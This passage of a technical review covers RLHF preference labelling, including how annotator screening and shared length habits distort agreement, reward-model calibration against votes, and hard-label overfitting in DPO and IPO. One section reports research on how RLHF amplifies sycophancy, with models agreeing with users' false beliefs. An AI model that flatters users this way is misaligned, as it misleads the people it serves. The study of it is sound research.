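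It can take little to change people's answers, as an experiment with a simple delivery game shows. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the game's scoring rules and asked them to compare two partial routes. People could judge a route by the points collected or by the quality of the decisions made along it. These standards can conflict, for example when a vehicle picks up coins while heading away from a much more valuable goal.

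The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard:

- **Displaying a number.** With about 40 people per group, they showed either each route's points or a measure of its decision quality, without telling anyone to use it. Choices moved significantly towards whichever standard people saw.
- **Training.** With ten people per group, they taught participants to calculate one of the measures and apply it. This also worked for both standards. In a different game, the training carried over for points but not for decision quality.
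- **Changing the question.** With nine people per group, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" This produced a small but significant shift towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the interventions changed how people turned those rules into a choice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as useful because a developer can bring people's choices closer to what the training algorithm assumes. They measured how well choices fitted each standard, not how often annotators agreed, but annotators who are all taught the same standard should agree more often on pairs where the standards conflict. The effect may be smaller for language models, since the two standards are less able to diverge over a single response than over a sequence of moves.

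Selecting annotators can have a similar effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes checking annotators against experts as the usual form of quality control, although people may legitimately prefer different responses. Coyne points out that OpenAI used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers when it recruited labelers for InstructGPT. The labelers' 72.6% agreement with one another therefore comes from a group chosen partly for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers.

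### What unanimity means for each role

Whether any of this is a problem depends on which of Coyne's three roles the developer gives annotators: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence or exercising authority.

Annotators who extend the designers' judgement apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When annotators have this role, a unanimous vote shows that they understood the standards in the same way. The designers may legitimately train and screen annotators, remove those who diverge, and overrule even a unanimous vote. Coyne thinks a yes-or-no label is often appropriate in this case, because the target is a single set of preferences and disagreement can count as noise.

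Annotators who give evidence about a fact, such as whether a proof is correct, should have relevant expertise. Their unanimity is then a reason for confidence, but only if the developer counts every vote. The annotators in the earlier example are each right 70% of the time, so three votes against two justify a credence of only 0.70. If a filter deletes the two dissenting votes, the developer will calculate 0.93 instead.

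Annotators can also give evidence about what a community prefers, as in the necklace example. In that case they should represent the community, and Coyne advises against using agreement to measure quality, because the developer is partly trying to learn how much people disagree. A unanimous vote is then evidence about the community only if the developer neither selected annotators for agreement nor removed the dissenters.

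Annotators with authority decide how the model should behave, even if there is no correct answer, and their authority comes from whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone annotator lacks this authority. The group needs to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the designers probably have to consent to its decisions. Majority rule is the usual starting point for settling disputes, and under that rule a three-to-zero vote has no more force than a two-to-one vote. Screening annotators for agreement with the designers undermines the annotators' authority altogether, and Coyne calls combining the roles of reflecting the designers' views and exercising authority "flatly inconsistent".

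Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's instructions asked labelers to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. It could also hide disagreement, since three people might choose the same response while one follows company policy, another guesses what the public thinks and the third gives a personal opinion. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable role for each.

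### When a shared habit decides every vote

Even without a filter, agreement is strong evidence about a fact only if annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, and neither response is favoured in advance. Now add a 5% chance that length decides the whole vote, so that everyone picks the longer response, A, whether or not it is better. After $n$ votes for A and none for B, the probability that A is better is

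$$\frac{0.95\times 0.8^n+0.05}{0.95\,(0.8^n+0.2^n)+0.10}$$

The numerator covers the two ways these votes can arise when A is better, through independent judgement or through the length habit. The denominator also includes the same two possibilities for when B is better.

| Votes for A | Credence if all votes are independent | Credence with the length habit | Chance that length decided the vote |
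|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Credence that A is better peaks at three unanimous votes and then falls. Even if A were better, ten independent annotators would all choose it only 11% of the time, whereas annotators who habitually choose the longer response would agree every time. A long run of agreement therefore becomes evidence that length decided the votes, in which case they give no information about quality.

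Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect in police line-ups. In their model, a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. In a badly run line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and the suspect has a 50% prior chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

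The 5% in the length example is made up, and the true figure surely varies between kinds of prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about length, so length doesn't decide every vote the same way on those pairs. Credence also doesn't have to keep falling as votes accumulate. Gunn and colleagues point out that it eventually rises again if the biased votes still depend slightly on the truth.

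A dissenting vote can make the case for A stronger. If nine annotators choose A and one chooses B, length can't have decided every vote, and credence in A rises to 0.99998, compared with 0.75 after ten votes out of ten. If annotators following the habit pick the longer response only 95% of the time, credence in A is about 0.94 after nine votes out of ten, still higher than the 0.82 after ten out of ten. NVIDIA's filter discards this kind of evidence. Given four scores of 2 and one of −2, it keeps three of the 2s and removes the −2, the only vote that counts against a shared habit.

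## Whether learned reward gaps track how far people agree

A reward model trained only on unanimous labels can still learn that people disagree if similar pairs have opposite labels. A developer can check whether it did by collecting new votes on pairs outside the training data and comparing the votes with the model's reward gaps on those pairs.

The comparison tests calibration. Among all pairs to which the model gives an implied probability of 0.8, about 80% of fresh votes should favour the higher-scored response. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for rankings of any length, and this test applies the definition to rankings of two items. Because the test pools votes across the whole group, a thousand pairs with one vote each are enough.

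### Votes and correct answers are different targets

Most reward-model benchmarks label one response as correct, rather than collecting fresh votes, and count how often the model scores that response higher. Measuring calibration against these labels can lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring it against votes. Suppose 80% of people prefer A in every pair of a test set, and the benchmark labels A as correct each time. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated against votes, but it looks 20 points underconfident on the benchmark because it is right 100% of the time. A model that always gives A a probability of 0.99 looks almost perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, but it overstates agreement among people by 19 points.

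The usual summary of such errors is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts predictions into bins and finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of votes in each bin. Here is an invented example with 200 fresh votes.

| Average prediction in the bin | Votes | Votes for the higher-scored response | Observed share | Difference |
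|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15, which is 0.085, or 8.5%.

A low ECE doesn't show that the gaps distinguish pairs people agree on from pairs that divide them. If 90% of people agree on half the pairs and 60% agree on the other half, a model that predicts 0.75 for every pair has an ECE of zero because its predictions are right on average, yet its gap is the same for both halves.

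### What reward models predict on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, once on majority labels and once on all the votes, each as a separate training example. They examined the reward gaps on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. An agreed preference is a pair where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie is one that most annotators called a tie.

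The table gives the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to the response it scored higher. Skywork is a public reward model with 27 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on MultiPref because its training data included HelpSteer2.

| Test data | Model | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Trained on majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
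| MultiPref | Trained on all votes | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| MultiPref | Skywork | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| HelpSteer2 | Trained on majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2 | Trained on all votes | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The figures for agreed preferences aren't obviously too high. With a uniform prior, four matching votes justify a prediction of 0.83. The figures for ties look worse than they are, because the measure is taken for whichever response the model scores higher and so can't fall below 0.5. If the gaps on tied pairs had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.9, the average would already be 0.66.

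Diverging pairs are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favour one response about as heavily on these pairs as on agreed preferences, even after training on all the votes. For example, one of their models predicts HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 instead of fitting comparisons. When they trained it on combined scores, its predictions for the two responses in a pair differed on average as follows.

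| Kind of pair | Average difference in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 1.57 |
| Diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Agreed ties | 0.86 |

The pairs that provoked strong preferences in opposite directions have a larger average reward gap than diverging pairs as a whole, and their average is 85% as large as the average for agreed preferences. One explanation is that the gap mostly reflects how noticeably two responses differ. For example, the two necklace answers differ greatly in length, which could produce strong opinions and a large reward gap even when people disagree about which answer is better.

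Language models that act as judges show a similar pattern. When Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the standard prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, it declared a winner on 73.1% of MultiPref's agreed preferences, 76.0% of the pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 42.6% of agreed ties. The judge could identify ties to some extent, but it declared a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they agreed on a preference.

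### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether any model could identify the diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For an ordinary reward model, they used a smaller reward gap as the sign of disagreement.

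Every ordinary reward model did slightly worse than guessing. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 after training on majority labels and 0.438 after training on all votes. Skywork scored 0.494, and Nemotron, a public model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400. On HelpSteer2, the scores ranged from 0.481 to 0.489.

Their alternative gives each response a mean reward and a variance. An annotator's reward for a response is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the difference between the two responses' draws determines the vote. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share of each answer matches the share among annotators. It also treats an annotator's two rewards as more closely correlated when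 more people called the pair a tie.

Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators, only 0.1% of them prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 23% prefer B, nearly half of them significantly. An ordinary reward model represents the difference for each pair with a single number. Training can shrink that number to reflect the dissent, but a small gap could then mean either that the population is divided or that it finds the responses nearly equal.

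| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model raised the AUROC on MultiPref by 0.16 with no loss of accuracy, measured as the share of individual votes the model predicts correctly. On HelpSteer2, the best result came from a model that predicts how likely annotators are to give a response each score from 1 to 5. Its disagreement score is high when it predicts that some annotators will give a 1 and others a 5.

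With an AUROC of 0.615, the new model still ranks an agreed pair as more divided than a disputed one 38% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a variance, because the model also learns from ties and preference strength. An earlier mean-and-variance method that ignored both reached only 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 0.533. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the annotators' full answers.

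Even so, the disagreement scores identify recognisable cases. Zhang and colleagues used the model of 1-to-5 scores to rank prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused. Another eight were too vague to have one clear interpretation.

### Better calibration results, mostly for other targets

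The early evidence was more encouraging. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward models trained on comparisons of helpfulness were well calibrated on held-out comparisons. Adding comparisons about harmlessness made them slightly underconfident. Calibration was measured against real human choices, which is the right target. The result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because a group of predictions can be right on average even if it includes both pairs people agree on and pairs they disagree on.

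Three papers from 2026 report calibration for newer reward models, but all of them use a target other than vote shares.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot responses, using users' follow-up messages as a sign of how satisfied they were. They report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models pick the correct response despite distractions of style, compared with 8.81% for an older model called ArmoRM. But they first used half of the test data to fit a scale and an offset that turn score gaps into probabilities, and this can produce a low ECE even when the gaps are uninformative. If the gaps were unrelated to correctness and the model was right 78% of the time, a scale of zero and a suitable offset would give every pair a confidence of 0.78 and an ECE close to zero. Accuracy rose to 87% on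 the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, which is better evidence that the gaps are related to correctness.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each quality rating from 1 to 9. The implied preference for answer A over answer B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, the method lowered the expected calibration error from 26.72% for the untrained language model to 10.62%. Extra training on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" lowered it to 5.18%. Calibration was measured against the same three labels, checked by GPT-4o and by people, so a model could be perfectly calibrated and still not show how many people prefer one good answer to another.

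The paper argues that a distribution over ratings can capture disagreement between annotators, for instance by having two peaks, but the basic training objective discourages this. The paper's analysis shows that each comparison pushes the chosen response's ratings towards 9 and the rejected one's towards 1. If nothing contradicts the label, the loss is lowest when all the probability is on 9 for the chosen response and on 1 for the rejected one, which again leaves no uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this on pairs where annotators disagree because they fit the spread to several people's answers.

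Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. They turned the four scores into probabilities of being the best response, using the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. (The formula in the paper's appendix divides the raw scores by their sum. Bradley-Terry scores would have to be exponentiated first, so the results are only meaningful if the researchers did that.)

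Thies and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more directly relevant to votes, although it didn't involve chatbots. They predicted how people rank films and German political parties. One method trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, and its probabilities matched people's choices well. When they converted those probabilities into one score per item, as a reward model requires, the calibration became poor. The datasets were small, with 602 and 170 rankings, but the results suggest that some of the error comes from reducing preferences to single scores and would remain even if the pairwise probabilities were accurate.

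### Two raters and an AI judge

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's confidence can track agreement between people. The researchers had the language model GPT-6 Luna play a student described to it and choose between two tutors' answers. They repeated each comparison 16 times, varying the order and labels of the answers, and converted the model's choices into a probability with a maximum of 0.9. Two of the researchers then judged 204 of the same comparisons without seeing the model's choices.

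| Judge's probability for its favourite | Comparisons | Average probability | Raters chose the favourite | Raters agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 38 | 0.59 | 62% | 55% |
| 0.7 to just below the maximum | 78 | 0.80 | 66% | 63% |
| At the maximum | 88 | 0.90 | 85% | 82% |

If each rater independently chose the favourite with probability 0.9, any two would agree 82% of the time, which is the rate in the bottom row. The judge was overconfident by 14 points in the middle row.

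These results come from a general-purpose language model given a written profile of the student, so they don't show that reward models trained on hard labels perform as well. Both raters wrote the paper, and one of them wrote the student profiles. They were estimating what someone else would prefer, so their disagreement partly reflects differences in interpretation. Still, the pattern suggests that the text of a comparison contains usable information about whether people will agree, and that ordinary reward models' weak results aren't inevitable.

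### When the usual winner has the lower average score

Even perfectly calibrated reward gaps can mislead someone who averages them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user states a false belief. Some responses correct the mistake, and others are sycophantic, meaning they agree with the user anyway. The paper constructs a case in which annotators usually prefer the agreeing response and the reward model matches the annotators exactly, yet agreeing responses have the lower average reward.

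The construction relies on a few terrible responses. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, and 80% of agreeing responses are pleasant. These beat a correction 80% of the time, so their reward is 1.39. The other 20% are terrible and almost never beat a correction, and their reward is −6. A random agreeing response then beats a random correction 64% of the time, but the average reward for agreeing is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 6, or about −0.09.

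The reversal happens because log-odds have no limit, so a handful of near-unanimous defeats can outweigh a large number of moderate victories.

Shapira and colleagues prove that when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is very strong, the average gap determines whether training makes the model more sycophantic. In the example above, a strong penalty (β = 100) very slightly reduces the odds of an agreeing response. With a weaker penalty, the highest rewards matter more than the average. At β = 1, the same rewards multiply the odds of agreement by 3.2, so the reversal has little practical effect here.

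Accurate preferences would rarely produce a dramatic version of this case. For agreeing responses to win 90% of the time and still have the lower average, the terrible ones would need a reward of about −44, which implies that they win roughly one time in $10^{19}$. No group of annotators could justify that figure, but a flexible reward model can reach such a gap by overfitting an uncontradicted hard label. Anyone who uses average gaps to measure what annotators favour should therefore check whether a few extreme pairs dominate the average.

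### Whether one factor could repair the gaps

If the gaps are too large, a developer might multiply them all by one number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities best match fresh votes. This is sensible when every gap is too large by the same proportion. For example, if the model gives gaps of 2.78 where 80% of people agree and 4.40 where 90% do, multiplying by 0.5 corrects both.

This kind of error also matters least in RLHF. The optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Developers who tune β by trying several values are already choosing a scale for the gaps, whether or not they check calibration.

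Rescaling the reward gaps can't fix the problem Zhang and colleagues found, because multiplying every gap by the same positive number leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC of 0.458, unchanged. In their model of helpfulness scores, the gap on the most divided pairs would also remain 85% of the gap on agreed preferences. For comparison, if 90% of people agree on one pair and 60% on another, the second gap should be less than a fifth of the first.

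Training on all the votes seems to have acted much like rescaling in their experiment. On MultiPref, it lowered the average probability from 0.79 to 0.67 for agreed preferences and from 0.66 to 0.58 for agreed ties. In log-odds, both averages fell by about half. For the model of helpfulness scores, the two gaps fell to 43% and 40% of their previous size. The extra votes lowered confidence everywhere, but not noticeably more where people disagreed.

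The AI judge's errors are harder to classify. Taken at face value, its three groups of comparisons need different factors, about 1.3, 0.5 and 0.8. But the groups are small, and a single factor of 0.7 fits within the 95% intervals that Puech and colleagues report for all three.

Rescaling rewards by a positive factor also can't change which response scores higher, so it can shrink a preference for the wrong response but not reverse it. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, the annotators' preferences don't fit any set of Bradley-Terry scores. The true log-odds favour agreeing responses by 0.32 on average, but the fitted rewards favour corrections by 0.07.

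A developer could fit a separate factor for each kind of comparison, such as a smaller one where the responses differ mainly in length. One fresh vote per pair is enough, given enough pairs of each kind. But the votes must include the dissenting ones. A filter like NVIDIA's would make people appear to agree more than they do, and the fitted factors would be too large.

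## What fitting certain labels does when data are few

In theory, a single uncontradicted hard label makes the optimal reward gap infinite and the penalty β ineffective. Real training stops well short of that, so the practical questions are how much harm training does before it stops and whether hard labels are the cause when a model gets worse.

### Three responses and three votes

Azar and colleagues tested their prediction on a problem with three possible responses and no prompt. The dataset held one vote on each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. The policy had one adjustable number per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps on batches of nine votes drawn at random from those three, which amounts to 54,000 passes over the data.

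DPO put all the probability on A at every β, while IPO left some probability on the other responses when β was large. Both methods used the same votes and the same number of passes, so only the loss can explain the difference.

Their next test involved a response that never wins a comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it gradually as β fell. They expect this to be the more common problem in real data, because a response that annotators see only once may easily never win. (The dataset printed for this test contains two opposite votes on A and B, which would leave DPO roughly where it started, so it is probably a misprint.)

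A last test used four responses and preferences that were not certain. Response D beat each of the others 75% of the time. Response A beat B 99% of the time but lost to C and D 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured D and DPO favoured A, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. That explanation is doubtful because, if annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores follow the share of votes won, which is 75% for D and about 50% for A. DPO's optimum should then favour D as well. Uneven sampling might explain the result, but the test is weak evidence about near-certain preferences.

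### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues next tested a language model. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used it to relabel every pair, treating its labels as the truth. These labels favoured the longer summary in 61% of the pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, so some sets favoured shorter summaries even though the reward model favoured longer ones overall.

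Fisch and colleagues started the policies from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, and trained them for 10,000 steps on batches of 16, about five passes through the data. They tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100, and used a validation set to choose the value and the checkpoint. They compared DPO and IPO with their own distillation method, which trains the policy to match the gaps between a reward model's scores. One version used a single reward model. Another used five, each trained on a subset of the data with a different length bias, and added a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

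Every method improved on the starting model. All the distilled policies beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, and the five-model version usually did best. The single reward model did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the differences nearly disappeared. DPO beat the starting model in 64.2% of comparisons, the single reward model in 65.6% and the five-model version in 65.8%. When compared directly, the single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

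These results are weak evidence that hard labels caused the problem. If they had, distillation should also have helped substantially on the helpfulness data, because the infinite optimum exists whether or not a dataset has a length bias. IPO's target is finite, yet IPO also lost on the biased summaries. The experiment mainly supports using separate reward models when the training pairs differ systematically from the judge's preferences. It also compares each method at its best checkpoint, which may well come before any collapse.

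### Why reward models got worse after one pass

Reward models have a related problem. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, and one-pass training became common. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute this overfitting to comparisons that are rare in the data.

In their example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. The thousand votes are enough to estimate the reward gap between responses 1 and 2 accurately. The single vote favours response 1 with probability 0.73 and response 3 with probability 0.27, and in either case the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. So 27% of the time, a fully trained reward model ranks response 3 highest, and a policy trained hard against that model will produce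 response 3, even though its true reward is 0.

Stopping training early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Suppose response 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2 and loses its only comparison with response 3. Response 1 then has 461 net wins and response 3 has 1, so the misleading vote barely changes the gap between them.

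The same rule underrates good responses that few people have seen. A response that wins 510 of 1,000 comparisons has 20 net wins, and one that wins all five of its comparisons has 5, so the mediocre response scores higher after one step. Zhu and colleagues consider this a useful caution towards poorly tested responses, but it also means that the score partly measures how often a response appeared.

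### Moving the labels towards the model's prediction

Their method, Iterative Data Smoothing, keeps training past the first pass but changes the labels as it goes. After each pass, it replaces the target $t$ for every pair with a mixture of the old target and the model's prediction:

$$t_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,t_{\text{old}}+\gamma\,\sigma(g)$$

Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.7 for their language models. If a pair has a hard label of 1 and the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.60 after the first pass, the new target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.72. If the second pass raises the prediction to 0.65, the next target is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.67. The target and prediction are then only 0.02 apart, so the pair has almost stopped affecting the model. If the model had instead predicted 0.20 after the first pass, the new target would be 0.44, which slightly favours the response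 the annotator rejected.

The method's equations also give a finite gap $g$ for unanimous pairs. Let $k$ be the speed of the label updates relative to the speed at which one vote moves the model. If all $n$ votes agree, the label and the prediction become equal when $\sigma(g)=1-kg/n$. With $k=1$, this gives the following results.

| Agreeing votes | Final probability | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
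| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.36 |

The method therefore behaves much like a prior, in that more votes lead to more confidence. The paper misses this case because its theorem gives indifference as the only resting point, which is correct when the votes are split. Running the method indefinitely would therefore erase every split preference, however lopsided, so a developer has to stop while the pairs with many votes are still close to their observed win rates.

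Zhu and colleagues tested reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data. They generated new labels at random from the probabilities of a larger reward model, so the true preferences were known and seldom certain. The loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes with ordinary training, but kept falling with the changing labels. They then trained a small policy against each reward model's best checkpoint. The policy's true reward began to decline within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model, but continued to rise under the one trained with changing labels.

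The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from better labels. Immediately after an update with γ = 0.7, the force on each pair is 30% of what the old label would have produced, because $t_{\text{new}}-\sigma(g)=0.3\,(t_{\text{old}}-\sigma(g))$. The method therefore also works like a learning rate that shrinks after every pass. Zhu and colleagues also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each pass. A fair control would train on the original labels with the same checkpointing and a similar learning-rate decay.

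### What later experiments found

Developers still worry about second passes. *RLBFF* (2025) trains Bradley-Terry reward models for only one pass over HelpSteer3-Preference because they are known to overfit beyond that. It trains generative reward models, which judge responses by producing text, for three passes. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its model of that name, describes reward models that memorise their data and collapse on a second pass. Cohere's training loss accepts soft labels, and in the final stage even the most trusted pairs get a target of 0.999 instead of 1. This limits the gap between the two responses' rewards only very loosely, since the target corresponds to a gap of about 6.9.

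The one-pass rule isn't universal. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several recent projects got strong results with two or more passes, and its own experiments use up to three. In those experiments, training on a subset of either of two preference datasets made reward models worse, while combining both datasets in full improved them. The harm from repetition probably depends on the dataset, the learning rate and the model.

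Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solved the equation for how the gap grows when DPO trains on a single pair. The time needed to reach a gap of $g$ from zero is proportional to $e^g+g-1$, so it grows roughly in proportion to the odds. The table's unit of time is the time needed to reach a probability of 0.8.

| Implied probability | Reward gap | Training time |
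|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 229 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 2,282 |

Extreme gaps therefore take a lot of training to reach, which helps explain why language models don't reach them in a few passes. Moderate overconfidence takes much less. If 80% of people prefer A, a developer who trains on a single vote for A for 23 times as long as it takes to reach 80% ends up with a model that predicts 99%.

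Xu and colleagues checked the theory on five model families, in runs of up to 2,000 steps. DPO's gaps grew logarithmically, as predicted, and IPO's levelled off. They also tested flipped labels. In theory, flipping 10% of the labels should stop DPO's reward gap at 2.20 and reduce IPO's target by a fifth. They fitted one constant to the runs without flips, kept it for the runs with flips, and report an error of about 8%. A flipped label limits the gap only if it acts on the same gap as the correct labels, so the models were probably not memorising each pair separately, at least within 2,000 steps.

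*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) warns that the reward gap can be high even when correct responses have become less likely than they were under the reference policy, as Fisch and colleagues' theory allows. The paper compares 16 DPO runs with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps, for agents that handle customer-service tasks. One run overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01.

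Longer training hurts, and nobody has fully explained why. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO trained on the full dataset did worse than DPO trained on 100,000 samples. The paper suggests overfitting to the training prompts as the cause but reports no test of this.

### Separating the causes

At least four things can go wrong at once in such experiments: the labels are hard, the model sees them repeatedly, the dataset covers few of the responses the model might write, and the model cannot represent the true preferences.

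The three-response experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of hard labels. The policy could represent any preference, every response appeared in the data, and IPO did not collapse when trained on the same votes the same number of times. But 54,000 passes is far from normal practice. The flipped-label runs add evidence from real language models, since contradicting votes limited the gap. Neither experiment uses annotators' real vote shares as targets. The most direct test would be to train on the same pairs with one vote and then with ten, holding the number of passes constant, and none of the language-model experiments above does this.

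Repeating the same votes in training matters in its own right. The clearest evidence comes from Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image classifiers, where hard votes did far less harm when each pass drew a new one. One pass over a large preference dataset is fairly safe for the same reason, since the model trains on each vote only once.

The choice of responses can matter even when every label is hard. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Llama 3 8B Instruct generated 400 responses to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The researchers built DPO pairs in several ways and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

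| Chosen and rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 16.6% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 45.2% |
| Best and worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Best of 400 and one two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |

The best and worst of 400 responses are furthest apart in reward, so a label of 1 should be most accurate for those pairs. Training on them still gave the weakest result of the three training sets. The model would almost never write the worst response of 400, so learning to avoid it teaches the model little about its usual mistakes.

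Fitting a label of 1 can do harm even in mathematics, where the label is sometimes plainly right and more votes would not change it. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that a correct solution and an incorrect one often share most of their steps. Pushing the incorrect solution's probability towards zero can therefore damage steps that the correct one needs.

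Misspecification is a separate problem. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can make a restricted policy worse even with unlimited votes and no recording errors, so neither hard labels nor small samples can explain the decline in their example. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study preferences that no set of scores can represent, however flexible the model. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. The ranking is consistent, but Bradley-Terry adds the score gaps for the first two pairs and predicts that 94% prefer A to C.

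Wills and colleagues bound how far DPO's loss on new comparisons can exceed the best possible loss. The bound adds up separate terms for limited model size, preferences that no set of scores can fit, and the limited number of pairs. If every three responses were like A, B and C above, the second term would be about 0.08, no matter how many votes the developer collected.

The bound is loose when data are few. Suppose the developer clips every score to between −5 and 5. At 95% confidence, one of the terms for limited data is 0.16 with 30,000 pairs and 0.86 with 1,000. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so with 1,000 pairs the theorem can't guarantee a better loss than guessing. Clipping also limits the gap between any two scores to 10, and the theorem assumes that no true preference is completely certain. It therefore applies to unanimous samples from divided populations,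 but only if the developer limits the scores, which ordinary DPO doesn't do.

### How far the practical brakes help

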